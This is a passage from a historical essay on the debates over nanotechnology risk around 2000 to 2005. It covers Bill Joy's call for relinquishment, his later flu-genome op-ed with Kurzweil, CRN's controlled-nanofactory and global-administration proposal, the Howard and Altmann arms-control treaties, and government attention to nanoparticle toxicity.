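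His concern was malicious use. He admitted that defenders would struggle against replicators built as weapons, and that people were deeply, though temporarily, vulnerable to engineered microbes. He even expected nanotechnology to let determined individuals extract uranium from seawater and make nuclear bombs.

He looked to openness for protection and recommended *The Transparent Society* by the science-fiction writer David Brin. People would have to give up some privacy to neighbours who had good reason to check that nobody next door was building a bomb, and look after lonely and angry people before they became dangerous. On relinquishment, he asked how Joy could guarantee, "without turning into a wolf yourself", that nobody else would pursue the technology.

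Toth-Fejel gives good reasons to think Joy was wrong that a simple laboratory accident could produce gray goo. But he accepts most of Joy's argument about the power of individuals. The difficulty of building a replicator only postpones the danger, and Toth-Fejel expected simple assemblers in less than 20 years. A society in which neighbours check each other for atomic bombs might also be no freer than one with Joy's inspectors.

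Joy told Walker that he worried less about villains than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody had foreseen. This creates a difficulty for relinquishment, because narrow safety rules might prevent most such accidents without anybody having to abandon a field. Relinquishment would also leave the danger from malice, since an attacker would carry on after honest people had abandoned the field. Joy's argument is strongest where honest work makes malice easier, as when researchers publish a discovery that somebody else can use as a weapon.

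### A difference of degree

Joy's opponents all accepted some limits. Max More approved of voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment of inherently dangerous methods when safer ones were available. He praised Drexler's idea of artificial "vitamins" and wanted more thought about how to limit a runaway artificial intelligence, but he expected less careful developers to refuse even these limits. Kurzweil went further and accepted regulators and police surveillance. He wrote that he and Joy both wanted technology to progress, and that any disagreement between them was about the "granularity" of relinquishment.

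Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" and never called for an end to everything in the three fields. He thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. But he did not list the technologies he meant, which made it easy for critics to assume that he wanted to ban all of nanotechnology. When Reiss pointed out that the essay had not dealt with what needed to be done, Joy said that a set of solutions would have made it less striking. He had published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay, and wished that more people had noticed it.

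By 2003 Joy was also asking less of governments. He told Reiss that centralised strategies did not work and that scientists should police themselves. On enforcement, he was now closer to More than to Kurzweil, who wanted the police to use surveillance. Self-policing differed greatly from the verification system Joy had described in 2000, and it would not stop a laboratory whose scientists all believed in what they were doing. Joy thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make scientists accept being told what to do.

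More and Joy still disagreed on basic points. More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, while Joy asked Reiss, "What are we in such a hurry for?" More also saw limits on the pursuit of knowledge as an attack on something valuable in itself, and he placed Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats. Joy thought that knowledge was good but could not be worth human extinction.

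### What Joy and Kurzweil said later

Joy told Reiss in 2003, "I stand by everything I wrote." He had since written two book manuscripts and published neither. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of September 2001. The second offered remedies, but he was not satisfied with them.

Joy and Kurzweil continued to appear together, for example in the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001), a recorded discussion. In October 2005 they took the same side. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the American government had put its full genome online. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), published in the *New York Times*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish".

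Kurzweil and Joy thought the published flu genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, since nobody would need plutonium to use it. Someone might make the virus from scratch or, more easily, add its eight published genes to an ordinary flu virus. The virus could kill tens of millions of people, compared with perhaps a million for an atomic bomb in a city. Supporters of publication argued that the genome would help scientists around the world detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy answered that researchers could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped make the virus so deadly, and share the full sequence only with scientists who gave suitable security assurances. They also called for international agreements among scientific organisations and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

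Kurzweil and Joy had each moved towards the other's position. Kurzweil now wanted to restrict a piece of knowledge, though a single genome is about as fine-grained as relinquishment can be. Joy, who in 2000 had thought such technologies were too powerful to defend against in time, was asking for a crash programme of defence. Their proposal fits the strongest part of Joy's original case, because the danger came from honest scientists publishing something that anybody could copy. But they admitted that withdrawing the genome would be like trying to get horses back into a barn.

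Kurzweil republished the article in December 2020 with a letter calling the issue "just as important today". He described himself as an optimist and a pragmatist, and supported organisations that would promote innovation while guarding people's safety. This position is close to what he had written in 2000.

Joy remained doubtful about technical solutions, saying in a TED talk quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* that more technology could not solve a problem with the management of technology. He has stayed interested in the subject. The Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements* announced a talk on computing since 1975 whose topics included managing technology and the future of artificial intelligence.

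Joy had given up campaigning by the time he spoke to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*. He called genetics the really dangerous form of nanotechnology, because it is compatible with human biology and its products can be contagious. He also saw risks in artificial intelligence, but said, "I don't know how to slow the thing down." He had decided to work on clean energy because he was better at inventing things than at lobbying.

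## The 2003 proposal for a global administration of nanofactories

Joy and Kurzweil both came to accept that some designs were too dangerous to share, but neither said much about who would decide which ones or enforce the decision. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder tried to answer those questions. In 2002 they founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small nonprofit in New York. Phoenix directed its research. Treder, its executive director, was a writer who had worked in management at technology and communications companies.

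In *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, Treder (2004) wrote that CRN often stood between people who opposed any regulation and people who wanted far too much. He quoted Phoenix's complaint that whenever CRN proposed anything, people seemed to hear an extreme version of it.

### A factory that asks permission

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, separated controlling factories from controlling their products. A car built by nanotechnology could no more turn into gray goo than a steel car could, but the factory that built it might also build weapons or more factories. An earlier study had treated regulation as a single scale running from a complete ban to no rules at all. Phoenix and Treder thought the authorities could safely let every household have a factory if they controlled what it could make.

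The proposed personal nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven. Inside it, molecular machines called fabricators would each make a tiny block and place it on a conveyor belt. Larger machinery would join the blocks into progressively bigger ones until the product was finished, a process called convergent assembly. The fabricators would be fastened in place and run on the factory's power, so one that broke loose could do nothing.

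Drexler's limited assemblers of 1986 would also have made only approved products. Phoenix and Treder considered a factory with a fixed list of designs, but it would not have been very useful, and a thief might have reprogrammed it. They preferred a factory that was permanently connected to a central controller and needed authorization for every job.

Product designers would work with ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms on a side. Each block would contain a billion atoms, still be several times smaller than a bacterium, and be able to hold a motor or a computer. Designers could combine blocks into almost anything, but the blocks would be too large to handle single molecules. As long as no block contained machinery for mechanosynthesis, nobody could use them to design a new fabricator.

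Suppose that an engineer wants to give villages a solar-powered pump that filters river water. Under CRN's scheme, the pump would go through roughly these steps:

1. The engineer designs it in a restricted program, which rejects any part smaller than a block. The simplest programs would be safe for children. More powerful products would require an engineering certificate, which the authority could withhold.
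2. If the filter has to manipulate chemicals, the engineer needs a function that ordinary programs lack. The authority considers the case and can refuse to allow it.
3. Software checks how much energy, power and computing ability the pump contains and whether it is mechanically sound. A very simple product might need no other safety check, but the authority can reject a design that fails.
4. The engineer asks a factory for a prototype. Nobody else can make the pump at this stage, and the controller can refuse the engineer too.
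5. Reviewers decide whether the pump is safe and works properly, much as government agencies now assess medicines. They can turn it down.
6. The owner of any patented part sets the terms for using it. Governments can also forbid the pump in their territory, and the authority marks the file accordingly.
7. The authority signs the design and adds it to a global catalogue. When a villager orders a pump, the controller can still refuse because the factory is in the wrong country or the customer has not paid. For a medical tool, it could require a doctor's request.
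8. The factory checks the signature and builds the pump. If somebody later finds a security flaw in that model of factory, the controller can disable it remotely.

The signature in the last two steps is a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can calculate for a particular file. If a user changed the pump's design, the signature would no longer match and the factory would refuse the job. Smart cards and digital telephones already used similar methods, and Phoenix and Treder thought the control system could be made "virtually unbreakable".

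The scheme is better at stopping people from designing new nanofactories than at recognising weapons. Software can check whether a design contains machinery for mechanosynthesis, but a small drone may be a toy or a weapon depending on what its owner attaches to it. Someone could also order harmless parts on different days and assemble them into a weapon by hand. Phoenix and Treder wanted to evaluate each product "on its own merits", which would miss such combinations. They acknowledged that product approval, unlike the locks on the factory, would depend partly on human institutions.

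### Three systems of ethics

Somebody would have to run the controller and the catalogue. In October 2003 Treder told an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany, that molecular manufacturing needed a new global administrative system because no existing body could manage all its benefits and risks. He argued for starting early because an international body might take as long as twenty years to create, and the technology could arrive sooner (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*, 2003).

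The Darmstadt paper built on an idea Phoenix had been developing for some time. In an article on the website Nanotechnology Now, he explained that he had taken two systems of ethics from Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival*. Guardian ethics suit armies, police forces and governments, which protect people and territory, while commercial ethics suit businesses. Phoenix added a third system, which he credited to Pat Gratton, for people who share things that anyone can copy, such as the programmers who wrote the free operating system Linux. Its name changed from "Idealist" to "Librarian" and finally to "Information" ethics.

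| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical group | Army or police force | Company | Open-source software project |
| Who gains from a transaction | One side, at the other's expense | Both sides | Everyone who wants a copy |
| Force | Relies on it | Shuns it | Shuns it |
| Trade | Shuns it | Relies on it | Shuns it |
| Openness | Deceives if the task requires it | Is honest | Publishes everything |
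| Tolerance of risk | Very low | Moderate | Very high |
| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |

The Finnish blog post *Kolme systeemiä* (2005) reprints parts of the Darmstadt paper, in which Phoenix and Treder also described how the three systems developed. In their account, living things first survived by taking what they needed. Trade became important after people took up farming, and unlimited sharing became possible only when computers made copying almost free.

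Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, expected nanofactories to make goods more like information. He estimated that a two-pound tabletop factory could copy itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of methanol. Once factories were that cheap, almost all the value of a water filter would be in its design, which a volunteer could give away.

He thought nanofactories would need all three kinds of organisation. Guardians would have to respond quickly and forcefully if somebody released a dangerous replicator. But they cling to tradition, so they would be bad at inventing things and might stop others from inventing. Companies would pay for development and make products convenient. They would tend to ignore long-term harm, and they have no obligation to people who can't pay. Volunteers would design things for those people, but they dislike authority and take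 more risks.

Phoenix did not think one organisation could follow all three sets of rules. A police force that trades becomes corrupt. American companies once sent men to beat up striking workers, and the Soviet Union ran its economy by guardian rules until it collapsed. Jacobs called such a mixture a "monstrous moral hybrid". But some mixtures work better than this suggests. Since the 1990s, the American drug regulator has charged fees to the companies it regulates, and it still rejects drugs, although critics worry that the fees affect its judgement.

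### How the three would work together

In an earlier Foresight Institute post, *Administering Nanotechnology*, Phoenix had described one way to combine the three systems, which he had worked out with Robert Chappell. They proposed an "interlateral organization" with a branch for each system. Each branch would agree on its own answer to a policy question, and then the three would negotiate a compromise. Scientists and ethicists would advise them but take no part in the decision. Phoenix compared the arrangement to the checks and balances of the United States government. The branches could be democratic internally, but the organization as a whole would rest on a balance of power.

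Phoenix wanted the administration to watch for people developing assemblers on their own, inspect military programmes, certify products and developers, and resolve conflicts between security, profit and humanitarian need. He also asked whether it should release designs for making mind-altering drugs or birth control. The guardian branch would include all the major industrial nations, and the commercial branch might look like a large consortium.

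By December 2002 Phoenix thought it would be hard to keep such different branches within one organisation. He now proposed several organisations that would share a network of nanofactories, as governments, companies and volunteers share the Internet. Guardians would regulate the network, companies would charge tolls, and volunteers would improve the network and its products. In October 2003 CRN asked for "a special administrative system", which could mean one organisation or several.

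The Internet is an awkward model for this plan. It grew quickly partly because people could add a website or a new service without asking a central body, whereas the nanofactory network would block everything the authority had not approved. Volunteers used to the freedom of Linux might find that hard to accept, and Phoenix worried that they would become frustrated and build illicit factories. He hoped that the training needed to design nanotechnology products would teach them a sense of responsibility.

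### Why CRN rejected the simpler choices

Phoenix and Treder rejected a ban for practical and moral reasons. They pointed out that China, Europe and Japan had thriving nanotechnology programmes, so no single government could stop the research. Most of the money went to materials and computer chips, however, which weakens this argument. Phoenix made a better one in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), published by the Federation of American Scientists. He estimated that a successful programme would cost billions of dollars at the time, but that improvements in related fields might reduce this to $100 million within a decade. Many companies and countries could afford that, so a ban would become harder to enforce every year. A ban would also delay cheap water filters, mosquito nets and computers for billions of poor people.

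Phoenix thought a national monopoly was likely to start a war, because no country could safely let a competitor control the technology and whoever gained a temporary lead would be tempted to attack. The winner might dominate the world and deny everyone else the technology, or a series of increasingly destructive wars might follow. CRN therefore wanted to prevent a monopoly by any nation, bloc or multinational company. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, Treder (2006) included this goal in his definition of responsible use, along with preventing an arms race and sharing the benefits widely.

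Treder did not expect separate national programmes to be stable either. In his 2005 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued, as Gubrud had, that molecular manufacturing would weaken both trade and nuclear deterrence. He also worried that rival groups within a country, each with its own factories, might stage coups or break the state into small, heavily armed "tribes". Economic shocks could add to the unrest. China, for example, relied on more than $40 billion of foreign investment a year, much of which might disappear if its customers could make their own goods at home.

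Free access would help criminals and terrorists, and would give anyone who wanted to spy on others cheap, tiny equipment. Treder made the point about misuse in the Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*: "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might." Phoenix argued in an article for the Federation of American Scientists that once weapons or the factories that made them had spread, guarding against guerrillas would mean inspecting "literally every cubic millimeter" or watching whole populations.

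CRN's proposed administration would hold a monopoly on granting permission, although many states would share in running it. Its main advantage over a national monopoly is that rival states might accept rules they had helped to write. This depends on how the members share control, which CRN left mostly unsettled.

### Who would control the controller

The controller would know what every factory made and where it was, and could shut down any or all of them. Phoenix and Treder suggested that a factory might permanently disable itself if it lost its connection. This would make tampering harder, but it would also let the controller destroy a disobedient country's manufacturing by cutting it off. An earthquake or an enemy's attack on the network might have the same result, when people most needed emergency supplies.

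Phoenix wrote that it was "crucial" for the guardians to be incorruptible, and he relied partly on their own ethics to ensure this. The rules against trading and mixing with outsiders were meant to prevent bribery. But guardian ethics also allow deception, which makes abuses harder for outsiders to find. Kantrowitz had warned that officials learn to use secrecy to protect themselves, and officials in a closed, loyal organisation would probably learn this faster than most.

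Phoenix's other protection was the balance between the three groups. He argued that an organisation that overreaches will eventually make bad decisions and lose to its rivals. But he admitted that this had taken a very long time in the Soviet Union, and that nanotechnology would develop too quickly for such slow corrections. The balance is also uneven, because only the guardians use force. Companies and programmers could refuse to cooperate, but they could hardly stop guardians who had seized the controller.

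If each of the three groups held part of the secret key and every design needed all three parts, no group could approve a weapon alone, and a thief would have to steal from all three. If the same rule applied to shutting down factories, the companies or volunteers could block an emergency shutdown or take too long to agree to one.

### One broken factory

Phoenix and Treder recognised that a single failure might defeat the plan. Anyone who learned how to make unapproved products could build an unrestricted factory and hand out copies. If a factory took a day to copy itself, there could be a billion unrestricted factories within a month.

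CRN's main defence was to catch the attacker early. A factory would report any attempt to open it, and the police would arrest the person responsible. The controller could also disable every factory of a model with a known flaw. These measures might work well against a burglar or a hobbyist in a country with a cooperative police force, but they would do little against a government that wanted to take a factory apart, because it would control the police. Even if the factory disabled itself, government engineers could study the remains or keep trying on hundreds of other factories until they succeeded.

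The number of factories also matters. Suppose there are 100 million of them, and that each has a one in a billion chance of being successfully broken open in a given year. If the chances are independent,

P(at least one success in a year) = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^100,000,000 ≈ 10 per cent

Over ten years, the chance would be 63 per cent. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because factories of the same model would share flaws. Phoenix and Treder compared their locks to the methods that film and music companies were adopting to prevent copying. In 1999 programmers had broken the protection on DVDs after one maker of player software failed to hide its key properly. A nanofactory would have better encryption and a constant connection, but the DVD case shows how one careless manufacturer can compromise the protection that all the others rely on.

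Somebody might also build an unrestricted factory from scratch. Phoenix and Treder expected a second development project to be "both far easier and far more dangerous" than the first. They wanted to make the approved factory widely available so that fewer people would have a reason to start such a project. This would satisfy people who wanted cheap goods, but not a state that wanted weapons the authority refused to make. The approved factories would also give that state cheaper and far more powerful computers, which might help its engineers design an unrestricted factory.

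### States with a lead

Phoenix thought a single international development programme might be safest. Its members would create the first nanofactory together, with the controls already built in, so no country would have to surrender an existing lead. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, he warned that a nation with its own established programme would be less likely to join. Leaders would have to accept "giving up some control in order to retain some control".

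That explains CRN's hurry, but it gives a leading state little reason to join. Phoenix had written in his earlier post for the Foresight Institute that each member would have to see joining as in its own interest, and that this would require unusual humility and a lot of education. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons had failed even though only one country had them at the time. CRN was asking states for more, because they would also have to put their civilian industries under a controller that could switch them off.

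Rothblatt suggested making membership profitable. Every country that signed her proposed treaty would receive a small share in IntelRep, an international organisation that would earn money from self-copying technology. Countries could buy more shares, and she imagined the United States taking 20 to 30 per cent. Members would enforce the rules at home and could send people to IntelRep for training. A share of the profits gives leading states a clearer reason to join than education does. But a state that can make nearly everything it needs may not care much about dividends, and its rivals may not trust an organisation in which it is the largest shareholder.

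CRN did not explain how its proposed administration would treat the members' armed forces. Phoenix and Treder wrote that national security would require limits on the weapons that factories could make, and Phoenix hoped that the system might help with arms control, provided that nations were kept from developing their own unmonitored factories. If members gave their armies unrestricted factories, the arms race could continue inside the system. If they did not, they would depend on the administration to defend them against any state that had stayed out.

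CRN's forecasts left little time to settle any of this. Treder (2005) wrote in *A Time to Prepare* that molecular manufacturing might arrive by 2010, would probably arrive by 2015 and would almost certainly arrive by 2020. If the administration took twenty years to create, governments that had started in 2003 would have finished in 2023, three years after the last of those dates. The forecast was wrong. Phoenix had said that every part of a nanofactory except the fabricator was within reach of existing engineering, but the fabricator has to do the chemistry.

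### The black market

CRN's proposal had to be strict enough to stop dangerous products without being so strict that people turned to illegal factories. Phoenix thought smuggling would be impossible to prevent, since a small factory could make a larger one, which could make thousands of copies. He therefore proposed giving the public legal factories that were as capable as possible. Users would pay no tax or royalty on freely donated designs, because any added cost would encourage illegal production.

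Phoenix also wanted the owners of commercial designs to control them as they wished, but a company could then charge a high price for a medical device that cost almost nothing to make, giving patients a strong reason to look for an illegal factory. He was aware of the problem. In 2003 he complained that the United States had blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization to provide affordable medicines to poor countries, and he feared the same would happen with nanofactories. He hoped volunteers would reduce the problem by designing free alternatives, although he expected these to be harder to use.

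Cheap legal goods would probably eliminate most ordinary smuggling, but they would not satisfy people who wanted weapons or forbidden drugs, the very people the restrictions are meant to stop. Governments have never managed to close the market in illegal drugs, but they can tolerate it because each sale does limited harm, whereas an illegal nanofactory could supply an army. CRN's light restrictions would reduce the number of people looking for such a factory and might make the rest easier to find, but the plan would still need the kind of policing that Treder feared would lead to "constant intrusive surveillance".

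### The 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler

CRN's design helped to change the wider debate about gray goo. In June 2004 Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in *Nanotechnology*, a journal of the British Institute of Physics. The Foresight Institute reprinted the abstract in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). Phoenix and Drexler argued that a manufacturing system did not need to move around, feed on natural resources or be able to evolve, and that small self-copying machines would be less efficient than a factory and harder to design. They concluded that nobody would have a good reason to make anything close to gray goo, and that governments could and should prohibit it.

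Phoenix and Drexler still expected rapid growth. A nanofactory bolted to a bench could make another nanofactory, so the doubling that alarmed Gubrud would continue without any free-roaming machines. They thought that weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract funding. They concluded that people should treat the dangers mainly as a problem of military competition and arms control.

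Newspapers had trouble conveying this message. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) noted that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that somebody might use it to make powerful weapons. He called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name. He also wished he had described desktop factories sooner, so that people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet instead of a swarm.

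The paper made CRN's factory look safer but made the proposed global administration look harder to achieve. If the worst danger was that a state would decide to build weapons, the administration most needed to control the same governments that would have to set it up and obey it. Locks and signed designs could restrain households much more easily than great powers.

### What became of CRN

CRN gradually turned from promoting its plan to asking what the plan should be. In February 2005 Phoenix presented an early version of *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) to a committee organised by the US National Academy of Sciences. Treder (2006) described a study in which groups of experts would define the problems themselves and compare economic, military, environmental and social policies before recommending anything. CRN also published a series of stories about possible futures. A note in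 its *Nano Tomorrows* said that the stories were not predictions, and that a policy that worked well in one might be dangerous in another.

Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, still traced the main danger to the availability and misuse of products. By 2014, however, Phoenix thought an open community of hobbyists and academics would develop the technology more safely than a government crash programme. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) describes this as "a reversal from his previous position". He expected the community's progress to be gradual and public, with no military component, so no country would be likely to gain a dangerous lead. He thought a secret government project might succeed in as little as ten years without any warning.

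Phoenix suggested paying a few scientists to design cheap tools that hobbyists could use to make more such tools. His model was RepRap, a project begun in 2005 to build a plastic printer that could print its own plastic parts. He thought hobbyists had a reasonable chance of making objects a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years, but he did not expect them to produce a nanofactory soon, because that would take too many resources and too much coordination. A larger organisation might therefore still have to take the last steps, which CRN's administration had been meant to control. Phoenix also wanted independent experts to check whether the technology was too dangerous for hobbyists to pursue. He still thought that attacking with nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier than defending against them.

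Few people have continued the work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had doubts about funding more of it. Its *Atomically Precise Manufacturing* said it was highly uncertain whether policy research would achieve much while scientists disagreed about whether the technology was possible. In the early 2020s, an online post called *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* estimated that the effort over roughly the previous five years had amounted to between zero and half of one full-time researcher. It recommended that two or three people spend at least half their time on the subject.

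## Treaty proposals and the response of governments, 2002 to 2005

By 2004 Phoenix and Drexler were describing molecular manufacturing mainly as an arms-control problem, and two specialists in that field had already taken it up. Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, drafted a treaty covering all of nanotechnology. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, wanted to ban only a short list of weapons and devices.

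### Howard's Inner Space Treaty

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, largely accepted Bill Joy's warning and proposed a treaty on "inner space", by which he meant the world of atoms and molecules. His model was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which states agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and to use the Moon only for peaceful purposes. He wrote two drafts because he thought negotiators would have to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it.

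Howard's milder draft follows the 1967 Outer Space Treaty article by article. For example, it forbids nations to claim inner space, just as the treaty forbids them to claim the Moon. States could engineer atoms freely for peaceful ends, but could not develop, test or deploy "any type of nanotechnological weapon". Each government would have to license and supervise its own companies and would be liable for damage they did abroad.

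Members would tell the United Nations, scientists and the public what experiments they were doing, where, and with what results. They would immediately report anything dangerous they found. A state could ask to watch another's experiments, on terms the two would negotiate. All facilities would be open to inspectors from other members on a reciprocal basis, after reasonable notice.

These rules suit lunar bases, which cannot be hidden at a week's notice, better than laboratories, where a technician can move a sample in an afternoon. Howard acknowledged that inspectors would face a far greater range of sites, closer to that of advanced biochemistry, and suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention. He did not define a nanotechnological weapon, which may be the harder problem. The transistors in computer chips were then shrinking to about 100 nanometres, the upper limit of the usual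 definition of nanotechnology. Within a few years, a ban read literally would have covered almost any new guided missile, because it would have contained such chips.

Howard's stricter draft would have banned all nanotechnological engineering, including civilian work. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would have conducted worldwide monitoring, carried out inspections when one member challenged another, and referred serious violators to the UN Security Council. The preamble repeats a phrase that the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used to describe the hydrogen bomb in 1949, "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Howard wanted to treat the atomic world as a wilderness, and he noted that the same logic would require abolishing nuclear power and nuclear research.

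This draft addresses Joy's fear that honest research gives knowledge to people who will misuse it. But it is open to Drexler's 1986 objection that chemistry and biology lead to nanotechnology in small steps, with no natural place to stop. Howard offered both texts as sketches to start a debate and saw no realistic prospect of early negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, had been entitled to discuss new weapons of mass destruction since 1978. It had left the item dormant, and in 2002 it was too deadlocked to take up anything new.

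### Altmann's preventive arms control

In a footnote in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2005) called Howard's idea "not very convincing". He had been working on an alternative for several years, partly with Mark Gubrud, who had argued in 1997 that armed nanotechnology powers could not coexist safely. The two published a paper in 2002 on the risks of military nanotechnology.

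Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits to a military technology before anyone deploys it. Altmann drew the case for acting early from the Cold War, when the superpowers made the nuclear balance less stable by putting several warheads on each missile, then found the change very hard to reverse. In his four-step method, researchers study the technology, examine how armed forces would use it, judge the result against a list of criteria, and design limits that inspectors could check.

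The ten criteria fall into three groups:

- **Law:** whether the weapon would undermine existing treaties, break the laws of war or be useful for mass destruction.
- **Stability:** whether it would make a surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race or spread easily to others.
- **Society:** whether it would endanger people, the environment, political life or services such as water and electricity, mostly in peacetime.

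An armed robot the size of an insect does badly on nearly all of them. It could serve as a landmine without meeting the legal definition of one, because it moves. Altmann thought that for at least a decade no such machine would be able to tell a soldier from a civilian or recognize an attempt to surrender. A state could send thousands into an enemy's command posts in peacetime. If the enemy found a few, it could not tell whether they were spying devices or weapons, and might strike first. Terrorists could use the same machines to inject a sleeping victim.

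Altmann also expected armies to compete for faster computers, stronger materials and better fuel cells, but he proposed no limits on those.

| Technology | Proposed limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained sensors | Ban below 3 to 5 cm | Important civilian uses |
| Small mobile machines, military or civilian | Ban below 20 to 50 cm | Surgery, narrow pipes, dangerous buildings, other planets |
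| Small missiles | Ban below 20 to 50 cm | Fireworks, lifelines for stranded ships |
| Guns and ammunition without metal | Ban | If urgently needed, makers must add metal patterns that detectors can see |
| Implants and other changes to the body | Ten-year moratorium, renewable | Medical treatment |
| Armed vehicles without a crew | Ban on reusable ones | Existing cruise missiles |
| Space weapons | Ban | Peaceful small satellites |

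He also wanted states to declare that the chemical and biological weapons treaties cover artificial devices small enough to enter the body or damage cells. Talks on inspections for the biological treaty had collapsed in 2001, and he called for them to start again.

The table shows why Altmann preferred specific limits to a ban on nanotechnology. An inspector can see that a machine is ten centimetres long, but cannot easily tell whether it contains nanotechnology. He therefore applied the size limit to all small robots, armed or unarmed, whatever they contained. He also wanted to avoid restricting useful work, and insisted that his limits should not hamper medical research at all. He proposed the moratorium on implants because he feared that armies would order soldiers to accept them and so settle an ethical question before the public had discussed it.

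Armed vehicles were harder to deal with. Altmann included remotely controlled ones in the ban because a state could build many of them and later make them autonomous by changing the software. If governments would not accept a ban, he wanted a human at least to make every decision to fire. He conceded that inspectors could not verify this in advance, but pointed out that the same is true of most of the laws of war.

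Altmann's size limits assumed that civilians would have little need for very small robots, which turned out to be wrong. Camera drones well under half a metre across became a popular consumer product in the 2010s, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of cheap small drones as bombs. Altmann had foreseen the military danger, but a ban would have had to come before small drones were widely sold.

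Altmann directed his case mainly at the United States, which he estimated was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He described it as probably "engaged in a virtual arms race with itself". He argued that it could hold back for years without falling behind, and that other states would eventually copy whatever it built. His long-term view was close to Gubrud's in 1997. Inspections strict enough to find tiny weapons would leave armies with few secrets, so states might have to stop relying on national forces and move towards an international monopoly of legitimate force.

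### Governments turn to particles

The campaign that governments did respond to concerned nanomaterials, which are much simpler than robots. They are substances in extremely fine form, such as the particles in some sunscreens. They cannot copy themselves, but they may be small enough to enter living cells. ETC Group (2002), a Canadian activist organisation, asked the heads of state due to meet in Johannesburg that August to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Semiconductor Digest noted that a later ETC report, *The Big Down*, also proposed shutting down all research on molecular manufacturing. But ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) based its case for a moratorium on the lack of safety tests for particles already in production.

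*Damning all nanomaterials would be damned silly*, a reply on the education site BioEd Online, objected that the air is already full of nanoparticles, many of them from car exhausts. Nanomaterials were too broad a category for a sensible ban, but the new ones could still be harmful. Two research teams put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats, and both found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary soot-like particles. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American nanotechnology programme, described these experiments and found very little other evidence. Papers on older kinds of ultrafine particle outnumbered those on engineered ones by about a hundred to one.

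In Britain the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in July 2004. They recommended a research programme on toxicity and wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new chemicals. In an annex on self-copying robots, they reported no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The British government agreed that more research was needed but at first announced no plan for any. Experts from 25 countries had met in Virginia in June 2004 and rejected a moratorium.

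The U.S. Congress showed the same shift of attention in its *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of molecular manufacturing that would identify the main technical barriers and, if possible, estimate when it might arrive. The final act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a nearly opposite process in which molecules jostle at random until they settle into a stable pattern, as water does when it freezes. Molecular manufacturing, as Drexler proposed it, would use a machine to put each molecule in place.

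Congress ordered another study, on responsible development, and the U.S. Code lists self-replicating machines first among the study's topics. The National Research Council carried out both studies. Its analysis of responsible development focused on environmental, health and safety research, for which the government planned to spend $38.5 million in 2006.

The fullest official discussion of the military side came from the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from NATO countries that can advise governments but not bind them. In April 2005 the German politician Lothar Ibrügger drafted *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* for one of its committees (Ibrügger, 2005). He summarised Howard's two treaties, Altmann's limits and Gubrud's warning about deterrence, but called the toxicity of particles a "more realistic" concern than gray goo. He quoted the Center for Responsible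 Nanotechnology as an opponent of moratoriums and classed it as "libertarian", although the center wanted a global administration.

Ibrügger urged parliaments to debate the subject and strengthen the existing treaties. He suggested considering a separate agreement on nanotechnology if progress proved as rapid as the enthusiasts expected. He reported that members of the German parliament had already asked their government to start discussing arms control. A study for the same parliament had gone further. It favoured preventive measures, such as a ban on machines able to copy themselves in nature, unless scientists could show that self-replicating robots were impossible.

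### Smalley's fingers and Drexler's answer

Throughout these debates, some people doubted that assemblers could work. The best known was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and was a leading promoter of nanotechnology in the government's broad sense of the term. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he gave two reasons why a robot that builds things by picking up single atoms would fail.

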